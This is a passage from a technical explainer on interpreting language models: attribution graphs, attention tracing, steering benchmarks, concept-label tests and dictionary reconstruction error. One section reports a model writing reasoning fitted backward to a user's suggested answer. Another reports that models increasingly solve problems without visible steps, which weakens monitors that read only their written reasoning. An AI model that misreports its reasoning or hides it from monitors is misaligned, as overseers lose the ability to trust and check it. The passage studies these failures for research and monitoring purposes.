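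The influence of "Dallas" on the output is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The error node's influence is 0.20 directly plus 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 through "Texas", or 0.40 in total. The replacement score is therefore 60%. The completeness score weights the output by 1 and "Texas" by 0.80, so it is (1 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.75) / 1.80, or 78%. Without the error node, both scores would be 100%.

The replacement score falls quickly as chains get longer. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at every step, a three-step chain has a replacement score of 0.8³, or about 51%, but its completeness score is still 80%.

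Ameisen and colleagues show the same pattern in two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completed with "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of features, had almost the same completeness score, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. Longer paths would explain most of that difference. If the replacement score is the completeness score multiplied by itself once per step, these scores imply paths of about 2.2 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and about four for the separate transcoders.

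Pruning lowers the scores further, because the removed nodes count as errors. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, one with 55 nodes scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58. A diagram that fits on a page therefore leaves out much more than the full graph does, so the scores reported with it should be those of the version the reader sees.

Because the calculation ignores signs and rescales the inputs of every node, neither score is a share of the logit. A replacement score of 0.61, for example, does not mean that concepts supplied 61% of a token's logit. A copy can also score high while working differently from the original model.

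### How often graphs help, and what they miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. Lindsey and colleagues developed the method, chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the rate for an arbitrary prompt could well be lower.

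Many failures come from freezing the attention patterns. When a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Sally". The graph shows that the model copied the name from the earlier mention, but not why the model attended to that word. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to the earlier letter B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

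Graphs also leave out inactive concepts, even though the absence of a concept can determine an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model gave a wrong answer when it should have declined would require explaining why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues find these inactive concepts by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin". This works only if the researcher already has an idea of what to compare.

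Error nodes sometimes hide nearly all the concepts behind an answer. In one test, the model refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

Long texts are also a practical problem, because every extra token adds active features at every layer. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs to predict whether code written by Gemma-2-2B is correct, kept at most 8,192 features per graph and skipped prompts of more than 550 characters, a limit that many ordinary questions to a chatbot exceed.

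### Explaining attention

A few months after the first graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended them to attention. An attention layer contains many heads, each with its own attention pattern. A head scores every pair of positions by multiplying the hidden state at the reading position (the query) and the hidden state at the position it might read from (the key) through a matrix of weights. If each hidden state is a sum of concepts and a remainder, the score is a sum over pairs:

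attention score = sum over *i*, *j* of aᵢ × bⱼ × (weight between query concept *i* and key concept *j*)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations, and the sum includes terms for the remainders and any constants. If the query contains "first name" with an activation of 2, the key contains "title before a name" with an activation of 3, and the weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The extended graph also records how much each head contributes to each edge, so a reader knows which scores to look up.

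For "Aunt Sally", this filled in the missing part. One set of heads matched "first name" at "Sally" with "title before a name" at "Aunt", and so marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. In the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features at option B attracted attention, and moving them to another option shifted the answer.

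To answer whether a banana is yellow, Claude 3.5 Haiku used some attention heads that respond when the colour and the fruit match, and others that respond when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but it did not clearly do this. Someone who assumed those two steps without looking inside the model would have explained its correct answer wrongly.

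The extension also has limitations. It explains the score for one pair of positions, whereas attention depends on how that score compares with all the others. To keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues also replaced transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer, so effects that pass through an MLP are approximated using gradients, and these approximations may hold only for the prompt being studied. In the multiple-choice example, error nodes still left part of how the "correct answer" features arose unexplained.

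### Tools for other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now draw graphs for open models. The free library *circuit-tracer* calculates the graphs from existing transcoders, displays them in a browser, and lets users set features to chosen values and see the output. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, uses the same library to provide graphs and reports their replacement and completeness scores.

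The main requirement is a set of transcoders for the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used them for Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a set for Gemma-3-4b-it, which accepts images as well as text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders.

Grouping is still slow, and the vision-language project relied on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph. One way to automate this is to run extra prompts that each vary a single concept, then group the features that respond similarly. This has worked on short factual prompts, but it can fail when the test prompts are in a different language from the original prompt.

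*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the same procedure but traces back from the score of a probe for some concept instead of from an output token. The resulting graph shows which earlier features made the concept detectable. This could help explain why "Texas" is in the final list, regardless of its effect on the answer.

### From input tokens to a built-in concept layer

A model with a built-in concept layer has a shorter route to trace, from input tokens to concepts and then from concepts to the output. Ismail and colleagues use integrated gradients for the first step, the method Nguyen applied to logits. The second step is the concept's contribution to the logit, which is exact.

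A gradient measures how much a concept's activation changes when the input changes slightly. Integrated gradients compares the real input with a neutral baseline, moves from one to the other in small steps, and averages the gradients along the way:

attribution of token *t* = (vector of *t* − vector of the baseline) · (average gradient of the activation)

The baseline in Guide Labs' models is the mask token, which was common in their training data.

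Averaging the gradients matters when one token's effect depends on another. Suppose the activation of a concept "Texas government" is the product of two numbers, 0.8 from "Dallas" and 1.0 from "capital", and that both are 0 in the baseline. Halfway from the baseline to the real input, they are 0.4 and 0.5. Each number's gradient is the other number, so the average gradient is 0.5 for "Dallas" and 0.4 for "capital". Their attributions are 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.4, which sum to the concept's activation of 0.8. Using only the gradients at the real input would give each token 0.8, for a sum of 1.6, twice the activation.

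The two links combine by multiplication. If the concept's direction and the weights of "Austin" have a dot product of 5, the concept contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 to the logit. "Dallas" and "capital" each account for 2.0 of that. If the concept were already active in the baseline, the tokens would account only for the increase.

This chain needs no transcoders, error nodes or frozen attention. But a concept layer exposes only the last step of the computation, so the chain cannot include an edge from "Texas" to "Austin". It could show that "Dallas" activated both, but not whether the model went through Texas or took the shortcut.

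### Answers that run to many tokens

Each attribution graph explains a single token, but a model that reasons in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it answers. Each token becomes input for the next, so part of the computation passes through the text.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, draw a graph of these connections. Its nodes are tokens or sentences, not concepts. For each generated token, a standard attribution method scores all the earlier tokens. The researchers set negative scores to zero, scale the rest to sum to 1, and multiply the scores along the paths back to the prompt.

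For example, suppose a model writes "Texas" before it writes "Austin". 90% of the influence on "Austin" comes from the written word "Texas" and 10% from "capital" in the prompt, while 80% of the influence on "Texas" comes from "Dallas" and 20% from "state". Multiplying the shares along each path gives "Dallas" 72%, "state" 18% and "capital" 10%. A method that counted only direct influence from the prompt would credit "capital" alone. Across several models and datasets, following the paths improved faithfulness scores by up to 40% on average. The drawback is that the graph cannot show when one token makes another less likely.

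*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) leaves out one step of the written reasoning at a time and fits linear equations for how the probability of each step depends on the earlier ones. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its scores matched the models' behaviour more closely than those of other methods. The first and last steps were especially influential. But linear equations cannot represent a step that matters only in combination with another, and leaving out a single step may have little effect if the text repeats its point later.

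Other papers have included concepts in the analysis by narrowing the task. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) draws attribution graphs only for selected tokens and combines them into a small graph for each sentence. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what training for reasoning added to a model and treats the base model's computation as fixed.

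None of these methods follows every concept through a long answer. A practical compromise is to use a token or step graph to find the earlier passages the answer depends on, then use attribution graphs to explain the few tokens in those passages where the reasoning could have gone another way, such as "Texas" in the example.

### Internal traces and written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can omit or misstate what drove its answer. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done it. The model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for the same answer showed the parallel routes for size and last digit, but no carrying. The model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, which is a separate skill from adding.

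A second example is more worrying, because the model wrote its steps to fit a suggested answer. It had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user suggested in the prompt that the answer was 4. Without a calculator, the model couldn't directly calculate the cosine, but it wrote down 0.8 as if it had. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggestion, the model changed its written reasoning to arrive at the new number.

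Written reasoning is sometimes accurate. For an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model calculating the square root of 64. The model reached the correct result regardless of what the user suggested.

The graphs were incomplete here too. They did not show why the model paid attention to the suggestion, because that depends on attention patterns. The researchers also had a good idea beforehand of what they would find. Detecting an unknown motive in an ordinary conversation would be harder.

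Written and internal traces cover different parts of the process, so both can be informative. The written text affects later tokens, and anyone can read it. The internal trace covers what happens between one token and the next, including steps that never appear in the text.

Those unwritten steps are becoming more important. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release and relies partly on their written reasoning to monitor them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

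One of these properties is that models need to write out their work on hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only the text would see the answer to such a problem but none of the reasoning. An internal trace could in principle recover the reasoning, but attribution graphs have so far worked on two-step questions and short sums, and these problems require far longer calculations.

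## Testing whether a concept trace is right

A trace that lists "sailing" as a reason for the word "harbour" can be wrong in two ways. The variable called "sailing" may have had little effect on the word, or it may have had the stated effect but represent something other than sailing. Either error can occur without the other, so each needs its own test. A causal test changes the variable and measures the effect on the output. A label test checks whether the name fits what activates the variable and what the variable promotes.

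### Predicting the effect of an edit

In a causal test, a researcher uses the trace to predict what an edit will do, makes the edit, and compares the result with the prediction. If the trace covers the final hidden state, the prediction for a token *y* is

predicted change in logit = (new activation − old activation) × (d · W_y)

Madsen and colleagues say that an attribution agrees with the model if

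|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance. The prediction has to come from the trace alone, before anyone runs the edited model.

In the earlier example of Steerling's concept layer, "harbour" had a logit of 8. "Sailing" contributed 4 of that with an activation of 0.5, so its dot product with the token's weights was 4 / 0.5 = 8. Removing "sailing" should therefore lower the logit by 4, and raising its activation to 0.6 should raise the logit by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Replacing "sailing" with "farming", at the same activation but with a dot product of 1, should lower the logit by 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

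Suppose the trace predicts that removing "sailing" will lower the logit from 8 to 4, and the tolerance is 0.5. If the logit falls to 4.3, the error is 0.3 and the trace passes. If it falls only to 6.5, the error is 2.5 and the trace fails.

Removing a concept tests whether the answer depended on it. Amplifying a concept shows that it can change the output, which it may do even if it played no part in the original answer. Swapping one concept for another tests whether later steps use the concept's content. For example, replacing "Texas" with "California" changed the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

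The tolerance should be small compared with the effects being predicted. If most edits change the logit by less than 0.5, a trace that always predicts no change would pass most tests at a tolerance of 0.5. A report should therefore compare the trace's error with the error from always predicting no change. A tolerance of 0.5 would also be too loose for testing an explanation of why "Sydney" scored higher than "Canberra", since the lead was only 0.5 logits.

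The test also needs a control, such as edits of the same size to randomly chosen concepts. If these change the answer as often as edits to the traced concepts do, the trace has not identified which concepts mattered.

### Why the layer of the edit matters

An edit at the last layer is almost guaranteed to pass. The output map is linear, so if the remainder and any rescaling stay fixed, the logit must change by exactly the predicted amount. Madsen and colleagues describe this as exact agreement, with ξ = 0. A layer with random directions would also pass, so passing here only confirms that the software calculates contributions correctly.

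An edit at an earlier layer is a harder test because the later layers respond to it. Attention may copy "sailing" back from positions the edit did not reach. An MLP may activate a concept that "sailing" had been suppressing. The logit of "harbour" might then fall by 1.5 instead of 4.

If "sailing" is active again in the final layer, later layers have rebuilt it. If it is absent there and the logit has still hardly moved, another route probably supports "harbour".

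Predicting the effect of an edit at an earlier layer requires a trace of the layers between the edit and the output, such as an attribution graph. Even a good graph can get the size of the effect wrong, because it holds the attention patterns fixed while the edited model recalculates them.

The exact prediction at the last layer also covers only one token. If the edit changes that token, the model generates the later tokens from a different context, so the original decomposition no longer applies.

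### Keeping the edited state realistic

An edit should also leave the model in a state similar to those that occurred in training. Madsen and colleagues call such an edit valid. For example, masking a word is valid if the model was trained on masked text. When the edit changes a concept's activation, they require the new value to be within the range observed in real text or sampled from that text.

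If "sailing" never exceeds 0.6 in ordinary text, setting it to 1 tests the model in unfamiliar conditions and may reveal little about how the model normally uses the concept. Even when each concept stays within its own range, the combination may never occur in real text, as when "sailing" is at zero but "regatta", "keel" and "harbour master" are all strongly active.

Many published interventions do not meet this standard. The Dallas experiment, for example, used negative activations, which never occur in normal use. If an edit puts the model in an unrealistic state and the answer disappears, that is weak evidence that the trace is right, because the edit may have just damaged the model. Damage is a less likely explanation for the swap that produced "Sacramento", since that edit led to a specific new answer.

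### Steering Steerling

Most tests of control over Steerling measure steering, which means amplifying or suppressing a concept while the model writes. Steering is a looser test than agreement because it checks whether the text moves towards the concept, without predicting by how much.

To amplify a concept, Madsen and colleagues add its direction to the hidden state at every masked position, in a chosen layer and every later one. They set the strength for each concept so that the direction's largest direct effect on any token's logit is the same for every concept. Because the edit passes through several layers before it reaches the concept layer, the exact agreement at the last layer does not guarantee that the edit will work.

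The researchers first tested the pretrained model on 72 random concepts. A language model gave each 128-token continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. For the prompting baseline, they added the concept's name and description to the prompt.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
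|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering made the concept more visible than prompting did but produced much worse text, so prompting had the better combined score. For about a third of the less frequent concepts, activations in the concept layer stayed near zero at every steering strength, even though the researchers were adding those concepts' directions to the hidden state.

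Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to the lack of injected concepts in pretraining. The design makes this plausible, because one part of the concept layer detects "sailing" and a separate part stores its direction. No pretraining loss directly trained the detector to respond when that direction is added.

Mid-training added this requirement. In four short phases, the researchers injected each concept at tokens labelled with it and added two losses. One rewarded the concept layer for activating the injected concept, and the other rewarded the model for predicting words typical of that concept.

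A shorter experiment separates the effect of the steering phases from the effect of further training. Ten billion tokens of ordinary mid-training, weighted towards mathematics, raised the combined score from 1.020 to 1.088. The same run with the steering phases added reached 1.189, with little change on ordinary benchmarks. About 40% of the improvement therefore came from ordinary mid-training.

Steering scored 1.148 on the final mid-trained model, close to the 1.156 for prompting. But the prompting score comes from the pretrained model, and mid-training may have improved prompting too, so the two scores do not show that steering has caught up.

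The combined score can also hide failures because it is computed from averages over samples. If one text shows the concept perfectly but is unreadable (2 and 0) and another reads well but lacks the concept (0 and 2), both averages are 1, so the combined score is also 1. The score is 0 when calculated for each text separately. The steering score on this stricter version rose from 0.843 to 0.963 with mid-training.

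An earlier evaluation in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows the same trade-off at a different point. It covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and had no prompting baseline. The concept score was only 0.783, but quality was 1.371, for a combined score of 0.997.

These results are better evidence that concepts can be used to control a model than that its traces are correct. A model can learn to write about sailing when someone injects "sailing", whether or not that concept influenced an earlier answer. A more relevant experiment is to remove a concept listed in the trace as contributing to a particular answer. Basu and colleagues came close to this when they tried unsuccessfully to correct Steerling's medical answers.

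### Suppression and harmful answers

Suppressing a concept for practical control can require a different edit from removing it. Removing the publishing concept raised the scores of unrelated tokens such as "breakpoints", so Madsen and colleagues subtract only a concept's positive contributions. They also push the hidden state away from the concept in earlier layers. The resulting edit produces better text but no longer tests the trace's full prediction, which includes the rise in unrelated tokens.

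Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied concept control to prompts about weapons, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. The share of prompts that produced harmful answers fell from 80% to 29% without fine-tuning. Guide Labs reports that this reduction was larger than the one from fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. However, the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA-8B model, not Steerling, so some of the difference may come from the models rather than the methods.

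The 29% also combines two edits, one that suppresses concepts that were active during a harmful answer and one that copies the concept activations of "I cannot help with that" into the model's response to a new prompt. Copying a refusal can prevent a harmful answer even if the audit identified the wrong concepts. To test the audit, one would have to suppress only the concepts it identified and compare the result with that of suppressing other concepts of similar strength. One would also have to measure the refusal rate on harmless prompts, since a model that refused everything would produce no harmful answers.

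### Fitted dictionaries on the same kind of test

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on two Gemma-2 models. They took 500 concept descriptions from the automatic labels of a public set of sparse autoencoders and had GPT-4o-mini write texts expressing each one. To make detection harder, some test texts without the concept used a related word in a different sense.

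The benchmark measures whether a method can detect the concept and whether it can steer the model towards it. Detection is scored by AUC, and steering by the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Steerling's combined score leaves out relevance, so the two sets of scores are not comparable. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

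| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average hidden states | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was much better than the autoencoders at steering. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, which is another example of the gap between the information a probe can read from a model and the information the model uses. Replacing the labelled autoencoder feature with one that detected the concept much better did not improve steering.

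Good detection was also less impressive than it looked, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The vocabulary of the test texts was enough to get most of the answers right.

The low steering scores cast doubt on whether a fitted feature can reliably control its labelled concept. They are weaker evidence against a trace that uses the feature, because steering amplifies a concept in an unrelated answer, whereas a trace describes the concept's role in an answer where it was already active. Wu and colleagues also attribute the low scores partly to the automatic labels, which tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts.

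### When a failed edit does not refute the trace

Small technical choices can decide whether steering works. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) used labelled prompts instead of sparse autoencoders to learn directions for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and fields of expertise. In a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, earlier methods steered fewer than half of these concepts, and the new method steered about 95%.

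Much of the difference came from which token's hidden state they used to learn the direction. Using one formatting token near the end of the prompt, they could steer 75% of fears and 73% of moods. Using another token two positions later, they could steer 10% of fears and 99% of moods. Choosing the token separately at each layer raised the overall success rate from 49% to 78%. The rest of the difference came from grading how strongly each prompt expressed the concept and from choosing which layers to edit.

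A researcher who had tried only the second token would have concluded that the model had almost no usable directions for fears. An edit that fails across several reasonable layers, positions and strengths is therefore stronger evidence against a trace than one that fails at a single setting. But trying many settings also gives a wrong trace more chances to succeed. To address this, Wu and colleagues choose the best strength on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

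### Concept leakage

A concept's name can be wrong even when the causal prediction is accurate. Leakage can make the name incomplete, as with the "sports" variable, which also carries information about gender.

Suppose a variable labeled "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in reports of men's matches and 0.5 in otherwise identical reports of women's matches, and its dot product with the weights of "he" is 2. It contributes 1.8 to the logit of "he" in a report of a men's match, and removing it lowers the logit by 1.8, as the trace predicts. But it contributes only 1.0 in a report of a women's match, so 0.8 of the 1.8 depends on gender, and a reader who sees only the label "sports" would not know that.

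Training can reward a model for leaking gender information through its "sports" activations, because that information helps it predict pronouns. The "sports" label does little to prevent this, since activations of 0.5 and 0.9 both satisfy it almost perfectly over a whole passage.

A tester can look for leakage by keeping the labelled concept the same, changing something else, and seeing whether the activation changes. Here, the tester could swap the genders in each sports report. The tester could also check the activation on texts about men and women that never mention sport.

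The same approach works for directions learned from examples. In *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied grammatical number, toxicity and requests that a model should refuse. In the training data, the context strongly predicted the label. For example, harmful requests might mostly be direct questions, and harmless ones mostly role-play. They then weakened, removed or reversed this relationship in the test data. A direction that captured the style of the requests instead of their harmfulness would do worse on that data.

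Transfer can also be poor without leakage, because a model may represent the same concept differently in different contexts. Karlekar and colleagues therefore learn one direction that all contexts share and a separate correction for each context. This detected concepts more accurately than standard methods when their representation changed between contexts. A label in a trace that was checked on news reports may therefore need another check before it is used for poems or code.

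### Can people recognise the concepts?

Steerling's known concepts come from Atlas, the pipeline that used a language model to name clusters of tags. A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people.

The annotators did not see the original texts. They saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept label:

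lift = frequency of the word in passages with the concept / frequency of the word in all passages

If "keel" is 200 times as common in passages labelled "sailing" as in the whole collection, its lift is 200.

In the first phase, nine annotators saw word lists for 100 concepts from across the library, without the concepts' names. They wrote a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. They judged the concept recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27%, and the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For about half of the concepts, the annotators were unanimous on whether the words were coherent.

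The second phase covered 34 of the concepts. Eight annotators rated how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1–5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar meaning | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in the library's subject tree | 2.08 |

Annotators gave related concepts low ratings, so they were not simply approving any plausible phrase. Atlas's names scored only 0.22 points higher than human names when the word lists were unclear, but about 0.5 points higher when the lists were clearer, which suggests that its names reflect real patterns in the words. The comparison doesn't show that machines are better at naming concepts in general, because Atlas had 50 to 100 tags for each cluster, while the people had only a word list and sometimes lacked the relevant expertise.

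The study does not test whether a variable inside Steerling matches its name. The word lists came from labelled text, and Atlas assigned the names before the model existed. If training had made the "sailing" variable respond to recipes instead, the annotators' ratings would have been the same.

### Labels that models write and judge

Madsen and colleagues check the variables themselves with the ratings described earlier, in which a language model compares each concept's name with the tokens that concept promotes most strongly. The mid-trained model's concepts averaged 3.77 out of 5. A 3 means the tokens partly represent the concept but include significant off-topic items, and a 4 means they mostly represent it.

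This is evidence about what the variables promote, but it has weaknesses. The average does not show how many concepts were rated 1 or 2. The judge, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, also wrote the tags and the concept names, so it may repeat its own mistakes. The human study supports the names but did not compare people's ratings of these token lists with the judge's.

The measure also uses only the strongest tokens. If the "sports" variable promotes "league", "coach" and "goal" most strongly, it could score 5 while also carrying information about gender. The measure doesn't test which texts activate the variable, either. Steerling's high AUC for detecting known concepts provides some evidence about that, but it relies on the Atlas classifier's imperfect labels.

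AxBench is a useful test of automatic labels for fitted dictionaries because it uses new texts written from each label, not the passages used to produce the label. The labelled feature ranked a text with the concept above one without it only about 70% of the time, while another feature in the same dictionary could do so about 92% of the time. Some labels were probably wrong, and others probably named a broader concept than the feature responded to.

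A high score from an automatic labelling test is not enough either, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionary scored almost as well as a fully trained one.

A better test of an important label uses new texts that fit it and near misses. One model can write the texts while another model, or preferably a person, judges the results without seeing the activations. The tester should also check whether the label predicts what happens to the output when the variable changes. For a trace with 160 concepts per token, this much testing is realistic only for the few concepts that the explanation depends on.

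### A checklist of failures

| Possible failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| The model did not use the concept | Removing it changes the answer no more than removing random concepts of similar strength |
| The trace misses a route or a response by later layers | Edits at the last layer match the prediction, but earlier edits do not |
| The edit creates an unrealistic state | The effect appears only outside the normal activation range, or the text becomes incoherent |
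| The edit does not reach the concept | The concept's activation stays near zero at every strength |
| The steering method is at fault | Success changes sharply with the layer, token position or strength |
| The variable carries extra information | Its activation changes when the labelled concept stays the same |
| The label is too broad | New texts that fit the label often fail to activate the variable |
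| The label is too narrow | The variable is often active in texts that do not fit the label |
| The label describes the inputs but not the effect | It predicts when the variable is active but not which tokens it promotes |
| The judge shares the labeller's mistakes | Ratings fall when people or a different model do the judging |
| The concept depends on the dictionary | It disappears when the dictionary is trained with another seed |

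## Finding out what the unexplained part contains

The size of a remainder gives little guidance on how to reduce it. A wider dictionary would help if the remainder holds concepts the dictionary has not learned, but not if it holds the dictionary's own mistakes. The remainder is a vector, so researchers can study its contents. Engels and colleagues did this in 2024 for dictionaries fitted to Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and later work has examined several of the explanations they considered.

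### Predicting the error from the hidden state

Engels and colleagues ran 300 texts of 1,024 tokens through the models and calculated the remainder r = h − ĥ at each position. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each text, which are easier to rebuild, and kept about 247,000 hidden states. On 150,000 of these they fitted a matrix B and a constant vector c to predict the remainder from the hidden state:

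r ≈ Bh + c

They then tested the formula on the other 97,000. The part of the remainder that the formula predicts is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error.

A missing concept should produce linear error. Suppose "sailing" has its own dimension in the hidden state and the dictionary has no direction for it. The remainder then equals the hidden state in that dimension, so B only has to copy that value.

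Now suppose the dictionary has the direction but sets activations below 0.5 to zero. True activations of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 then leave errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0 and 0. The best straight line through these points accounts for only 45% of the variation in the errors. The split is therefore imperfect, because it counts some of the dictionary's own mistakes as linear error.

In the main result, linear functions of the hidden state predicted about half of the variation in the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its squared length. The full ranges were 15 to 72% for the vector and 70 to 95% for the squared length. The vector was harder to predict when the dictionary was wider or had more active directions.

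Missing concepts would make the squared length of the error predictable with a linear calculation. For example, two missing concepts might be at right angles, one with strength 2 whenever it is active and the other with strength 3. When both are active, the squared length of the error is 2² + 3² = 13. Multiplying each concept's current strength by its usual strength and adding the results is a linear calculation, and it also gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13. It is also correct when only one concept is active.

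Short reconstructions cannot be the whole explanation. Reconstructions from the Gemma dictionaries were about 10% too short. If that were the only error, the remainder would point along the hidden state, but the predicted error had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it.

Adding directions to a dictionary shrank its errors, but the largest errors mostly stayed on the same tokens. Multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on a token by one fixed number predicted a larger dictionary's error on that token well.

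In the middle layers, linear error shrank as dictionaries got wider, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant if the number of active directions was fixed. For example, a dictionary might leave 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear error, and a wider one might leave 12.5% unexplained, one fifth of it linear error. Nonlinear error is 10% of the variance in both cases.

In some other layers, though, nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries got wider, but few dictionaries were available to test this. It also fell when more directions could be active at once, so it depends on the sparsity setting as well as on the model.

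### Are the two kinds of error really different?

Engels and colleagues trained one new dictionary on the linear part of the error and another on the nonlinear part. The error came from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with about 16,000 directions, and the two parts were about equal in size. The new dictionary for linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for nonlinear error. Automatic labels for the linear-error dictionary's directions also scored about 5 percentage points higher.

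Both results are in the expected direction, but the gap is modest. If linear error consisted mostly of ordinary concepts that had not yet been assigned a direction, a new dictionary would probably rebuild more than 46% of it.

The researchers also measured how much each part of the error matters to the model's predictions. They replaced the hidden state with the reconstruction plus one part of the error and recorded how much of the lost predictive ability returned. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 normally and 2.3 with the reconstruction alone. If adding back the linear error lowers the loss to 2.15, it reverses half of the increase.

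In the experiment, each part of the error recovered roughly as much as its size would suggest, with linear error possibly recovering slightly more. Analysts therefore can't dismiss nonlinear error as harmless noise.

Gurnee found in 2024 that reconstruction errors raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Engels and colleagues note that this gap disappeared in follow-up studies that used a fairer comparison, in which the random change pointed along the difference between two real hidden states. Models seem to be sensitive to the directions in which their hidden states normally vary, and the errors lie partly in those directions.

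Engels and colleagues propose that the remainder has three sources:

remainder = concepts not yet learned + dense structure + errors the dictionary introduces

Dense structure means anything that a few directions cannot represent. They suggest that the first two sources mostly produce linear error and the last mostly nonlinear error. To test this, they used a dictionary's reconstructions as artificial hidden states, whose correct directions they knew, and added noise to these states and to new reconstructions of them. The noise in the hidden states had a correlation of 0.98 with their estimate of dense structure, and the noise in the new reconstructions had a correlation of 0.90 with their estimate of introduced error.

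The method did not work as expected on artificial data made from random directions, so it depends on the hidden states having the right kind of structure. The match between each source and each kind of error is a plausible hypothesis. Later studies give more direct evidence about some of the sources.

### Rare concepts

A dictionary with a limited number of directions reduces its average error most by learning common concepts first. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work in which dictionaries learned chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in an order that their frequency largely predicted. Concepts rarer than the last one learned stay in the remainder.

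If so, training on specialised text should mainly reduce linear error, because concepts that are rare on the web are common in such text. O'Neill and colleagues found this with their medical dictionaries. The unexplained part was smaller, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. The new directions included ones for taste sensations and infectious mononucleosis.

This is the best evidence that part of the remainder consists of ordinary concepts that a general dictionary was too small to include. But some of the improvement may have come from the text's format, because the researchers put all 195,000 training examples into the same question-and-answer layout, which a general dictionary would have been less likely to learn.

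Someone explaining a medical answer may gain more from training a dictionary on medical text than from widening a general one.

### Directions active almost everywhere

Sparse dictionaries suit concepts that are usually absent. A quantity that matters at every token, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, always uses up one of the few active directions.

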